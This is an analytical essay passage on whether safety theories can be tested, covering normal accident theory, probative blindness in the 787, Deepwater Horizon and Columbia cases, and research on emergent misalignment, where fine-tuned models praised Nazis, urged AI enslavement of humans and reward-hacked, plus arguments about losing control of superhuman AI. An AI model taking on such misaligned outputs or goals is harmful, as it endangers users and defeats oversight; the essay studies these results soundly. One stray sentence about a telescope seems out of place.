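The Australian safety researcher Andrew Hopkins has been one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which ones, that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy. He later wrote in *Issues in safety science* that it "fails to explain any real accident", and in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) he questions whether it fits even the accident that inspired it.

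Perrow largely concedes the first objection. He says that the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. It is to his credit that he did not claim these famous disasters for his theory, but excluding them leaves it with few cases, and which cases remain depends on a judgement made after the event. As Leveson and colleagues point out, Perrow's definitions separate the two kinds of accident only by whether anyone could have anticipated how the failures would combine. Once investigators know what happened, they can usually find someone who might have anticipated it.

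Hopkins also argues that later attempts to expand the theory have replaced it. Sagan, for example, added that groups within an organisation pursue their own interests at the expense of safety. Perrow welcomed this as a further reason why accidents are inevitable. In Lakatos's terms, though, Sagan's addition changes the theory's core, since conflicts of interest can cause accidents in simple systems too.

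Perrow charted whole industries by their complexity and coupling, and he admitted that he might have inferred an industry's position from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents instead of from its design. If air traffic control had few accidents, for example, he might have concluded that it could not be very complex and then looked for evidence of that. He wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and that researchers would have to test the scheme on other systems with more rigorous concepts. To the extent that he placed industries according to their accidents, the match between the chart and the accident record is not evidence for the theory.

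Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's chart does not match the accident record anyway. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, yet there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion and airlines had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is low on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as counterexamples to Perrow's rating of manufacturing as safe, but this is unfair because he lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. He can also answer the point about mining, since he expects simple systems to have component failures and does not predict how many. A fair test would count only system accidents, which requires a definition that people can apply without first knowing the accident record.

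### Safety as a problem of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues think both sides went wrong by classifying industries instead of designs. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. If they are right, its safety fits Perrow's theory. Anyone can check the sectors and the spacing without knowing how many aircraft have crashed, so the argument doesn't depend on inferring loose coupling from a good safety record.

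They also object that high reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records and then credited those records to whatever practices they found there. Airlines, hospitals or oil companies with bad records may have had the same practices. The chosen organisations were also unusual. Their technology was stable, their staff understood it almost completely, and in peacetime they had few goals that conflicted with safety. The sailor who aborts a landing, for example, can make only one decision, and it nearly always leads to a safe state. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off.

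In Leveson's view, both theories also confuse safety with reliability. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. The landing legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, as expected, but the software interpreted it as touchdown and shut off the engines. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the constraints that keep a system safe are missing or badly enforced. An analyst lists these constraints, identifies who or what enforces each one, and checks whether these controllers have an accurate picture of the system.

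As an explanation of accidents, this last claim can hardly be proved wrong. After any accident, an analyst can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so saying that the constraint was missing or badly enforced adds little to the fact that the accident happened. STAMP is easier to test as a tool, because engineers can check whether it finds more hazards than older methods do before an accident happens. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that scientific evaluations of the new tools, and comparisons with traditional ones, are beginning.

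Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends a different theory against Leveson's criticism. The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson had described the model as a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. Hopkins replies that Reason assumed the next barrier will normally hold when one fails, and that each failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. He finds nothing wrong with Leveson's own model, STAMP, but considers it very similar to Reason's.

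Hopkins adds that preventing accidents does not require predicting them, only learning how people could have prevented past ones. He is right that nobody needs to forecast a particular disaster, but an investigator who recommends a remedy is predicting that accidents will be rarer with it than without it. Hopkins admits that every accident has infinitely many necessary causes, including the fact that the injured worker came in that day, and he recommends concentrating on those that someone can control. An investigator who picks one of these could still be wrong about the remedy, and the accident that suggested it cannot show whether it works.

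### Tests on accidents that nobody used to build the theory

Very few such tests exist. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted how rarely anyone had tested the theory since Perrow's book appeared in 1984, and reported a new test. For that test, according to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Frederick Wolf scored refineries with an index that used their process units, pipes and junctions to estimate how many states each plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions.

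Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. If there were no relationship, chance would produce one this strong about once in a hundred studies. Wolf argued that tight budgets can make a plant tightly coupled.

These studies could have contradicted Perrow's theory, which makes them better evidence for it than another account of Three Mile Island. They are less useful for deciding between his theory and high reliability theory. An index that counts units and pipes tends to rise with the size of the plant, and anyone would expect a bigger plant to leak more often. High reliability theorists would also expect a refinery short of money to train its staff less and leak more. Some releases are also not system accidents, the only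 kind Perrow called inevitable.

Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes systems hard to understand. He set out in advance which results would count, then had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This supports this step of the argument but does not show that accidents follow from it.

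High reliability theory has less support from new cases, because its main evidence comes from the organisations that suggested it. Sagan compared the two theories directly on near misses that were new to both, but other readers can interpret those near misses differently. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies both theories to the same two accidents, a train collision at Åsta and a blow-out on the Snorre A oil platform. Explaining an accident from several perspectives may suggest more remedies, but it tests a theory only if someone has said beforehand what the theory rules out.

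### When a safety check cannot bring bad news

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, observe that accident theorists usually explain disasters by an organisation's general character, and seldom examine the particular moments when people could have changed their minds about the danger. They study these moments. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Three conditions must hold:

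- Someone carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
- People intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety.
- The organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result.

The beliefs that matter are those of the people who decide on designs and operations, and they often did not do the analysis.

The third condition alone is too broad. A safe system will usually pass a good test, and people who already thought it safe will go on thinking so. But the test was not blind, because a dangerous system would have failed it and changed their minds. Rae and Alexander avoided defining blindness by whether a belief was correct, since people can usually judge that only in hindsight. For their case studies, they added a fourth requirement that the accident documents link the activity to one of the accident's causes, which excludes most sound tests of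 safe systems.

They chose four major accidents in which, according to existing accounts, beliefs about safety had played a significant part. From official reports and supporting documents they listed every safety activity, and compared each one with four rival descriptions:

| Rival description | How it differs from probative blindness |
|---|---|
| Activity not performed | Nobody did it, though they perhaps should have |
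| Neither blind nor safe | People became aware of the danger but did not respond effectively |
| Not intended to be probative | Nobody expected it to reveal anything |
| Irrelevant | The documents did not link it to a cause of this accident |

Each rival explanation differs from blindness on exactly one condition, so researchers could rule out the rivals one at a time. An activity that matched a rival did not count as blindness, which guarded against finding blindness everywhere.

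### Four accidents

In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners when a short circuit in one cell spread to its neighbours. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through a cell in 2006 and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit would not spread or start a fire. It had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature or fully reproduced the installation on the aircraft. Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's assessment without finding the problem. Because the later assessments relied on the earlier ones, the apparent agreement of the four organisations was not independent evidence that the battery was safe.

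GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either. If sound and defective batteries are equally likely to pass a scan, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a battery is sound, however many batteries the company scans.

On the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the check did show the danger. The crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed low if the seal was sound, but it rose in all three attempts. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe. They then measured the pressure in a smaller pipe, where it stayed low, and accepted that as a pass even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still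 high. The well blew out on 20 April 2010 and 11 people died. The cement had also been unstable in the first three of four laboratory tests, and the people responsible had blamed the tests.

Davidson had noted his telescope's fault before anyone analysed the 1919 eclipse plates, but nobody had heard of the bladder effect until the crew needed to explain the readings.

NASA engineers made a similar choice in 2003, after a large piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. A program called Crater predicted dangerous damage. The engineers thought Crater overestimated the damage and used their own judgement to reach a lower figure. Crater may well have overestimated damage in the cases NASA had validated it for, but this impact was far outside that range. The engineers were uneasy and asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on, and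 their doubts became less prominent as the analysis reached the mission's managers. Columbia broke up on re-entry.

Before an earlier flight, a briefing had estimated the chance of losing foam from that area at 1%. The briefing left out several known losses and assumed that flights with no record had lost no foam. A review after the accident put the chance at 10%.

The fourth case is a 2009 Australian programme that paid for home insulation and drew many untrained workers into the trade. Four of them died, two by electrocution while fixing reflective foil with metal staples. Industry representatives had told officials early on about deaths from foil in New Zealand. The officials then held risk workshops, but the risk register they produced left out training, competence and workplace safety. Rae and Alexander call this loss of existing knowledge through assessment "retrograde probative amnesia".

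### Why checks go blind

Rae and Alexander offer seven causes as cautious hypotheses. One is a strong prior belief in safety, which affects how people explain an anomaly. An anomaly means that either the system or the check has a problem, and people who are already sure the system is safe will blame the check. The space shuttle program, for example, had flown 111 successful missions before Columbia's last flight.

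Three more concern what people want from a check. They may want to show that they followed a procedure, count the check as a success only if it finds nothing, or want certainty and closure. People can do this even when they care about safety. In all four cases, senior managers expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, which their organisations supplied. The reviewer of a 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the people writing its safety case had started out believing that the Nimrod was safe. Anyone writing a safety case for an AI system risks doing the same.

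The other three are practical. The analysts may lack the skill or information to do the work, they may be cut off from the people who design or run the system, or nobody may have the time or money to fix what they find. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before, and the Australian officials treated their starting date as fixed.

### What hindsight leaves out

Rae and Alexander had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed. Without this assumption, someone who launches a shuttle in the mistaken belief that it is safe looks the same in the records as someone who launches it knowing the danger. Some language in the Columbia report suggests that managers knowingly accepted the risk. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence for that and classified the reviews as blind, but a reader who suspects negligence could classify them as "neither blind nor safe". Rae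 and Alexander also accepted the official reports' causal claims at face value, and testimony about beliefs is unreliable once witnesses know the outcome.

A more serious limit is that every case ended in an accident. Rae and Alexander say that the seven conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that run safety-critical systems. If 90% of organisations without an accident have a given condition and all of those with one do, finding it after an accident has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Perrow similarly complains that investigators blame an accident on conditions A and B without visiting the plants that had both conditions but no accident. He also describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. After the leak, they returned, found "an accident waiting" to happen, and fined the owner. The inspectors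 may have missed the danger on their first visit, but their later finding doesn't show that they had become better at detecting it, because they already knew about the leak.

Rae and Alexander therefore want researchers to study organisations that have had no accident and to count how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or in how people operate it. A low count could mean that the checks miss dangers or that the systems are already safe. Planting a known fault and seeing whether the check finds it would help tell the two apart.

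## Explanations of emergent misalignment given after the result

Researchers can retrain a language model many times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with an accident like an oil-rig blowout. Explanations of how models behave should therefore be easier to test than explanations of accidents. Emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, is a good case for checking this. Its most popular explanation is that the bad examples lead the model to play a worse character. That idea is older than the result, but nobody seems to have used it to predict what the experiment would show.

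### Training on insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples were about 6,000 short coding exercises in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant's reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It chose leading Nazis as dinner party guests, suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On the eight questions the team highlighted, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

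The team also varied the training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw unmentioned | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security course | Largely absent |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Yes |

The security-course version is the most informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that, given this result, the code alone does not determine what the fine-tuning installs. Any explanation has to account for the effect of the surrounding request.

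In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. Another group trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found misalignment rates of around 40%, with less damage to the models' coherence.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. One critic complained that the headline rates came from hand-picked questions, and that a Qwen model in the original paper gave misaligned answers only 4–5% of the time. But that model's rate was about the same on preregistered questions, so the selection of questions can't explain it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

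### What researchers expected

Before releasing the paper, the team gave other researchers a list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. Most respondents found the real results surprising. They could not adjust their answers to fit the outcome, because they did not know which results were real.

Respondents' surprise at the result doesn't show that persona theories failed to predict it. Suppose a respondent thought a persona theory had a 20% chance of being right, and that emergent misalignment had a probability of 50% if the theory was right and 2% if it was wrong. The respondent would have given the result a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6%, and would have been surprised by it. The result should then have raised their confidence in the theory from 20% to 0.1/0.116, or 86%.

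The survey is better evidence against later claims that the result was obvious. If a persona theory clearly implied the result, researchers who knew the theory should have been able to predict it. However, the team collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, and asked respondents for their own opinions rather than what any particular theory implied.

### The persona selection model

Persona explanations spread quickly after the result was published. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offered one four months later. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic give the fullest statement of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), and they do not claim that it is original.

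A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave. Marks and colleagues call these personas. Companies then train the model further to answer users, which refines one persona, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the request in that way. They expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character.

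Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is less likely to be a competent, ethical helper and more likely to be malicious or sarcastic. Training on such code therefore shifts the Assistant towards malice, even in conversations about other things. If the user asked for insecure code, supplying it is not a sign of malice, so the Assistant should not change much. This explains the result of the security-course control, which an explanation based only on the code could not.

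Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against the persona selection model, but they admit that this is often hard to judge. They discuss several awkward cases, such as language models that can do advanced mathematics but state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. To explain these, they imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have been using the number to send a coded message. Only the coded message would be evidence against the persona selection model, and they think the language models' strange mistakes resemble the first two cases.

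That repair is fair when the model lacks the knowledge, since an engineer can test for that knowledge. It is less convincing for another example from Marks and colleagues, in which the model plainly had the right answer. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to reconcile two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it tends to say "no" to simple yes-or-no questions. They present this as their best guess, and someone would need to test it separately before using it to defend the theory.

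Marks and colleagues also do not know how complete their account is, or whether some models have goals that belong to no persona. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing as the user, not the Assistant. The version without the later training generally put the odds near even. This might mean that the Assistant's preferences leak into other text, or that they are not really the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues think observations like this do little to settle the question.

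*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model also does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. A harmful model would fit the theory whether it described itself as harmful or as kind.

### Ten bits for simulator theory

Simulator theory, an older and broader version of the idea, dates from a 2022 essay by a writer called janus. According to the theory, a language model simulates whatever might have produced the text it is continuing, including people, but is not itself an agent. A supporter has since reviewed eight papers in a two-part online series, beginning with work by Evans's team, and counts them as strong support for the theory.

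OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to write insecure code. When they asked the model for its thoughts on gender roles, its reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona". The review takes this to be the internet troll that simulator theory would lead us to expect, and counts it as "a good 10 bits or more of evidence" relative to random chance. Ten bits is a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

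The review's author probably had not settled on an expected persona before reading the result. The first part of the review lists the characters who might insert security flaws unasked: a criminal hacker, a spy or disgruntled employee, a lecturer's assistant preparing teaching examples, an AI researcher trying to break models, and a troll, to whom the author gives at most about 20%. The author drew up this list knowing that the model had praised Nazis, and only the troll would obviously do that. "Bad boy" also suits the hacker and the disgruntled employee. Later the review discusses the internal feature that most strongly controls the misbehaviour, which responds to a passage about two German airmen laughing over buildings they had shelled. The review counts this as the troll too, because it considers trolls would-be war criminals in peacetime, but this makes "troll" broad enough to cover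 most unpleasant people.

The review's own 20% figure also makes ten bits of evidence hard to reach. If simulator theory gave the troll a probability of 20%, the rival hypothesis would have to give it about 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000. Random chance might give a probability that low, but nobody is proposing it as the explanation. Suppose the rival is that fine-tuning damaged the model's restraints, so that it wrote more like an ordinary person online. If the probability of a crude, swaggering answer to a question about gender is 5% under that hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 4, which is two bits.

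Other successes in the review have a similar weakness. The review argues that bad medical or legal advice could come from an incompetent adviser as well as a malicious one, so a model trained on it should often be simply wrong. OpenAI's results are consistent with this: models trained on bad advice scored 61–92% for factual incorrectness, and the model trained on insecure code scored very low. But anyone would expect training on wrong answers to produce wrong answers. In another experiment, researchers gave dangerous advice only in examples labelled "Country: Singapore", and the model began to reason that users from Singapore might like danger. The review counts this as a success too, but it is hard to think of a conclusion the model could have drawn about Singapore that the theory would have ruled out.

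The review does cite one real forecast. More than a year before the insecure-code result, its author had warned that language models already contain every manipulative habit found in human writing, and that reinforcement learning would strengthen whichever ones worked. This predicts flattery well, since human raters reward it. It also partly anticipates emergent misalignment, because it holds that the bad behaviour is already in the model. But it does not predict the surprising part of the result, that rewarding one bad habit would bring out others that nobody had rewarded.

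The review admits that nobody guided by simulator theory ran these experiments first, warns that people easily fool themselves about what was obvious, and says that some of the papers add little. It also points out that Evans's team did not set out to support the theory. This is a reasonable argument that nobody selected the experiments to favor the theory, but the interpretations could still have been selected afterwards.

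### Careless programmers and malicious ones

In the discussion under the persona selection post, a critic accused supporters of explaining the result in hindsight. If the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, the critic argued, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the Assistant had become a careless programmer. The critic also argued that emergent misalignment should count against the persona selection model, because it implies that nearly everyone who writes insecure code is malicious.

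One of the post's authors replied that the examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no apparent reason. The critic answered that programmers do this all the time to make error messages go away. The author's main reply was that it matters whether the fine-tuned model is malicious more often than the original model, not what proportion of programmers are malicious.

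Small, invented numbers show what each side gets right. Of every 1,000 characters the Assistant might be, let 1 be malicious, 50 careless and 949 competent. In any one exercise, let a malicious character insert a flaw 50% of the time, a careless one 10% and a competent one 0.1%. If training worked exactly like Bayes' rule, the probabilities would change as follows:

| Insecure examples | Malicious | Careless | Competent |
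|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

After one example, the programmer is probably careless, as the critic says, although the author is right that malice has become 78 times as likely as it was before. After three examples, malice is the best explanation, because each one favours it over carelessness by five to one.

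Now suppose that careless programmers insert flaws as often as malicious ones, 10% of the time. The examples then can't distinguish a careless Assistant from a malicious one, so careless characters stay 50 times as likely however many examples there are. The probability of malice rises from 0.1% to about 2% and goes no higher. The author's claim about direction therefore holds in both versions, but the size of the effect depends on how characteristic of malice the code is. The two of them disagreed about that after seeing the result.

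Predicting only the direction of the effect is not much of a commitment. If 2% of answers were malicious, a sample of 100 would contain none about 13% of the time, and a supporter could say that the rise was too small to see. The author said that an absence of emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the persona selection model, only that it would have been absurd to count it as support. That position is consistent. If the effect had a probability of 30% under the model and 3% under the alternatives, seeing it would favour the model by ten to one, and not seeing it would favour the alternatives by only about 1.4 to one. But this argument requires someone to have assigned the 30% before the result, and the survey suggests that few people would have done so with any confidence.

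The table also raises a difficulty that neither of them pressed. With thousands of examples, the first set of numbers makes malice practically certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. Some malicious characters, such as spies, would behave well in other conversations, and fine-tuning may move a model only part of the way toward such a character. Marks and colleagues think it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as pure Bayesian updating. These replies are sensible, but they leave the expected rate of misaligned answers as a free parameter, set to match the observed 20%.

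The author also denied that anyone had decided to write about personas and then gone looking for evidence, saying that emergent misalignment had helped persuade the author and many others of the account. I see no reason to doubt this, but because the result helped persuade the account's supporters, they need other results to test it.

### Archaic bird names

The critic found another experiment much harder to reinterpret. Betley, Evans and colleagues had fine-tuned a model to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century, naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and giving the number of American states as 38.

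Suppose one writer in 1,000 in the training text is from the nineteenth century and uses old bird names half the time, while modern writers use them one time in 10,000. One old name then multiplies the odds that the writer is from the nineteenth century by 5,000, from 1:999 to about 5:1. To get the opposite prediction, the critic needed a large group of modern people who use old bird names for fun. If one modern writer in 100 used them as often as the nineteenth-century writers did, this group would outnumber the nineteenth-century writers by ten to one, and more examples would not change that ratio. The critic suggested that some obscure part of the internet might be big enough, but could not name one and conceded that the idea was far-fetched.

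The bird-name experiment leaves less room for interpretation than the insecure-code experiment. People can argue about whether a security flaw suggests malice or haste, but hardly anyone would have said that old bird names suggest the present day. In a similar experiment, a model trained on the former German names of cities now mostly in Poland or the Czech Republic often answered as if it were in Germany between the 1910s and the 1940s. Training on the names of current German cities had no such effect.

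One model described itself as an AI developed in the nineteenth century. This seems to conflict with the persona account, since no Victorian could have been an AI. The review attributes the response to steampunk fiction in the training text, in which Victorian machines can think. That may be right, but if any mixture of traits counts as a persona once it appears in some novel, very little could count against the account.

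### Rival explanations

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning breaks the controls OpenAI had added to GPT-4o, so the model goes back to imitating ordinary human text. Its authors formed this idea after trying a few prompts, such as asking the model to behave as if drunk, and then tested it on slightly altered versions of some of those prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more likely to be human. This was a weak test because similar prompts had suggested the idea, and because it didn't include the models trained on secure code for comparison. One of the original paper's authors replied that those models had also become less coherent, and that the important question was whether the insecure-code model was more human-like than they were. The replication's authors acknowledge that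 the sinister numbers don't fit their idea. The effect that Wang and colleagues found in models without safety training doesn't fit it either, because those models had fewer controls to break.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the model partly loses its ability to play characters. They had four models answer a morality questionnaire while playing various characters, and measured how much the answers varied between characters and how consistent they were within each one. After training on insecure code, variation between characters rose by 55% on average and consistency fell by 65%. Training on secure code left the variation almost unchanged and reduced consistency by less.

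Costa and Vicente offer this as an addition to the persona account, but one of their findings fits poorly with the account's simplest version. When the insecure-code models answered without being told to play a character, their scores clustered near the top of the scale, unlike those of the original models when told to play toxic characters. If fine-tuning had only selected a toxic character, the two sets of scores should be similar. A supporter could say that the damaged model was playing the toxic character badly, much as Marks and colleagues compare some attacks on models to getting a story's author drunk. But the persona account would then fit the scores whether or not they matched.

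Another explanation does not involve a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the model's answers become less misaligned as the questions become less similar to the fine-tuning data. Bad examples written as requests for advice, a form closer to the test questions, caused more misalignment than examples with the same meaning written as code to complete. On this view, emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training data. A malicious character might also behave worse in some settings than others, but the persona account does not predict by how much.

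In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans defended a persona explanation by arguing that an assistant who is malicious about code but ethical about everything else would have a very odd personality, so the model assigns more probability to a generally bad one. But his team also trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous if they contained seafood and were otherwise normal. That model behaved well unless a question involved the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

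A personality that is wicked only about the sea is at least as odd as one that is wicked only about code. The distance explanation accounts for this result without any added assumptions, since questions about the sea are closer to the poisoned recipes than other questions are. Supporters of the persona explanation have to add that the model learned two characters and a rule for switching between them. This is quite possible, because models switch characters easily, but it weakens the argument that odd personalities are improbable. Evans still thinks the persona explanation is the leading one, and he told Qureshi that nobody has a full explanation.

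### Predictions made before the experiment

Some of the work published in 2026 fixed what "persona" referred to before looking at the outcome. Wang and colleagues had found their "toxic persona" feature by comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and picking out what had changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reversed the order. Its authors identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning, and then tested whether misalignment depended on them:

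| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the model's activity | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the weight updates instead | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the directions added | up to 45.4% |

The prediction that removing directions present before fine-tuning would reduce the harmful behaviour could easily have failed. If fine-tuning had built that behaviour from scratch, removing those directions should have made little difference. The result is strong evidence that the model already contained something that misalignment depends on. It is weaker evidence that the model contained a character, since anyone who called the same directions "harmfulness" would have made the same prediction.

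In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Because they had chosen features that cause harmful behaviour, they were almost certain to find harmful text of some kind. But if that text had been mostly hacking manuals, the persona account would have looked less plausible.

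*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested the prediction that bad habits learned under a persona spread more widely when that persona is closer to the model's default one. The researchers first trained the model to write as it would by default while playing a character such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor", then trained it to misbehave in that role. The prediction held in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, a measure of how narrowly the behaviour stayed within the role fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor.

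If each of the nine conditions had independently had a 50% chance of going the predicted way, all nine would have done so once in 512 attempts. The result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the conditions shared a method and an earlier experiment in the same paper had already linked closeness with spread. The distance explanation also seems to imply the result, since two roles that produce similar text are close together, so the successful prediction does little to distinguish between the rival explanations.

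*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had a less favourable outcome. It tested whether including more text about well-behaved AI in the initial training would make models behave better. The added text did improve their behaviour, which Marks and colleagues cite as a prediction of the persona selection model. But the improved models were not resistant to emergent misalignment. All four models developed it after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

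Whether this failure counts against the persona account depends on how much resistance the account implied the extra text would give. In the table of programmers, each insecure example favoured malice over carelessness by five to one. Making malice ten times less likely at the start would therefore delay its rise by only two examples, and fine-tuning uses thousands. Supporters using those numbers should have expected the failure. But if the extra text had protected the models, supporters could have credited a better stock of characters, and nobody had ruled that out beforehand.

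Two further studies measured how well anyone can predict these effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a behaviour in the area they were trained on with how often they showed it elsewhere. They found an approximate relationship of the form:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in training area)

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If the intercept a were −1 and the slope b were 1, a model that misbehaved 50% of the time in its training area would do so about 16% of the time elsewhere, and one that reached 84% would reach 50% elsewhere. Models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families fell on roughly the same line. Changing the length or speed of training mostly moved a model along the line, while fine-tuning only the later layers could make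 the line for unsafe behaviour less steep. A new model could clearly miss this line, so the claim is easier to refute than "malice will increase". But Mukherjee and colleagues found the pattern in their data and called it surprising. The persona account had not predicted the slope or explained why the choice of layers should change it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) posed more than 5,000 questions about whether a given model, fine-tuned on given data, would develop a given fault, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of fault. Leading language models were not naturally good at answering them. This is a discouraging sign for the simulator theory review's recommendation to anticipate such faults by asking a language model what motives might lie behind a set of training examples. However, the basic method asked the models to predict the fault directly, without first working out what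 sort of character would have written the data.

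## The dispute over whether the case for AI catastrophe can be tested

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make a forecast about AI systems that nobody has built. Their book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025).

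They start from the claim that training gives an AI motives only loosely connected to what its developers intended. They compare training with evolution, which in effect trained people to pass on their genes. Prehistoric people did this well, but their descendants invented birth control and had fewer children. An AI's odd motives might likewise happen to make it helpful in ordinary use, but lead it to pursue something quite different once it has more power.

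### Six cases and two readings

In the book's online appendix, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they say look just like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, and not at all like what we would see if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all six fit a "human drives" theory better, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

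Neither side cites a forecast of these cases based on either theory. The two middle columns below therefore reconstruct what a supporter of each theory could have expected, and the last column gives an observation that might have distinguished the two theories.

| Case | On "human drives" | On "alien drives" | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
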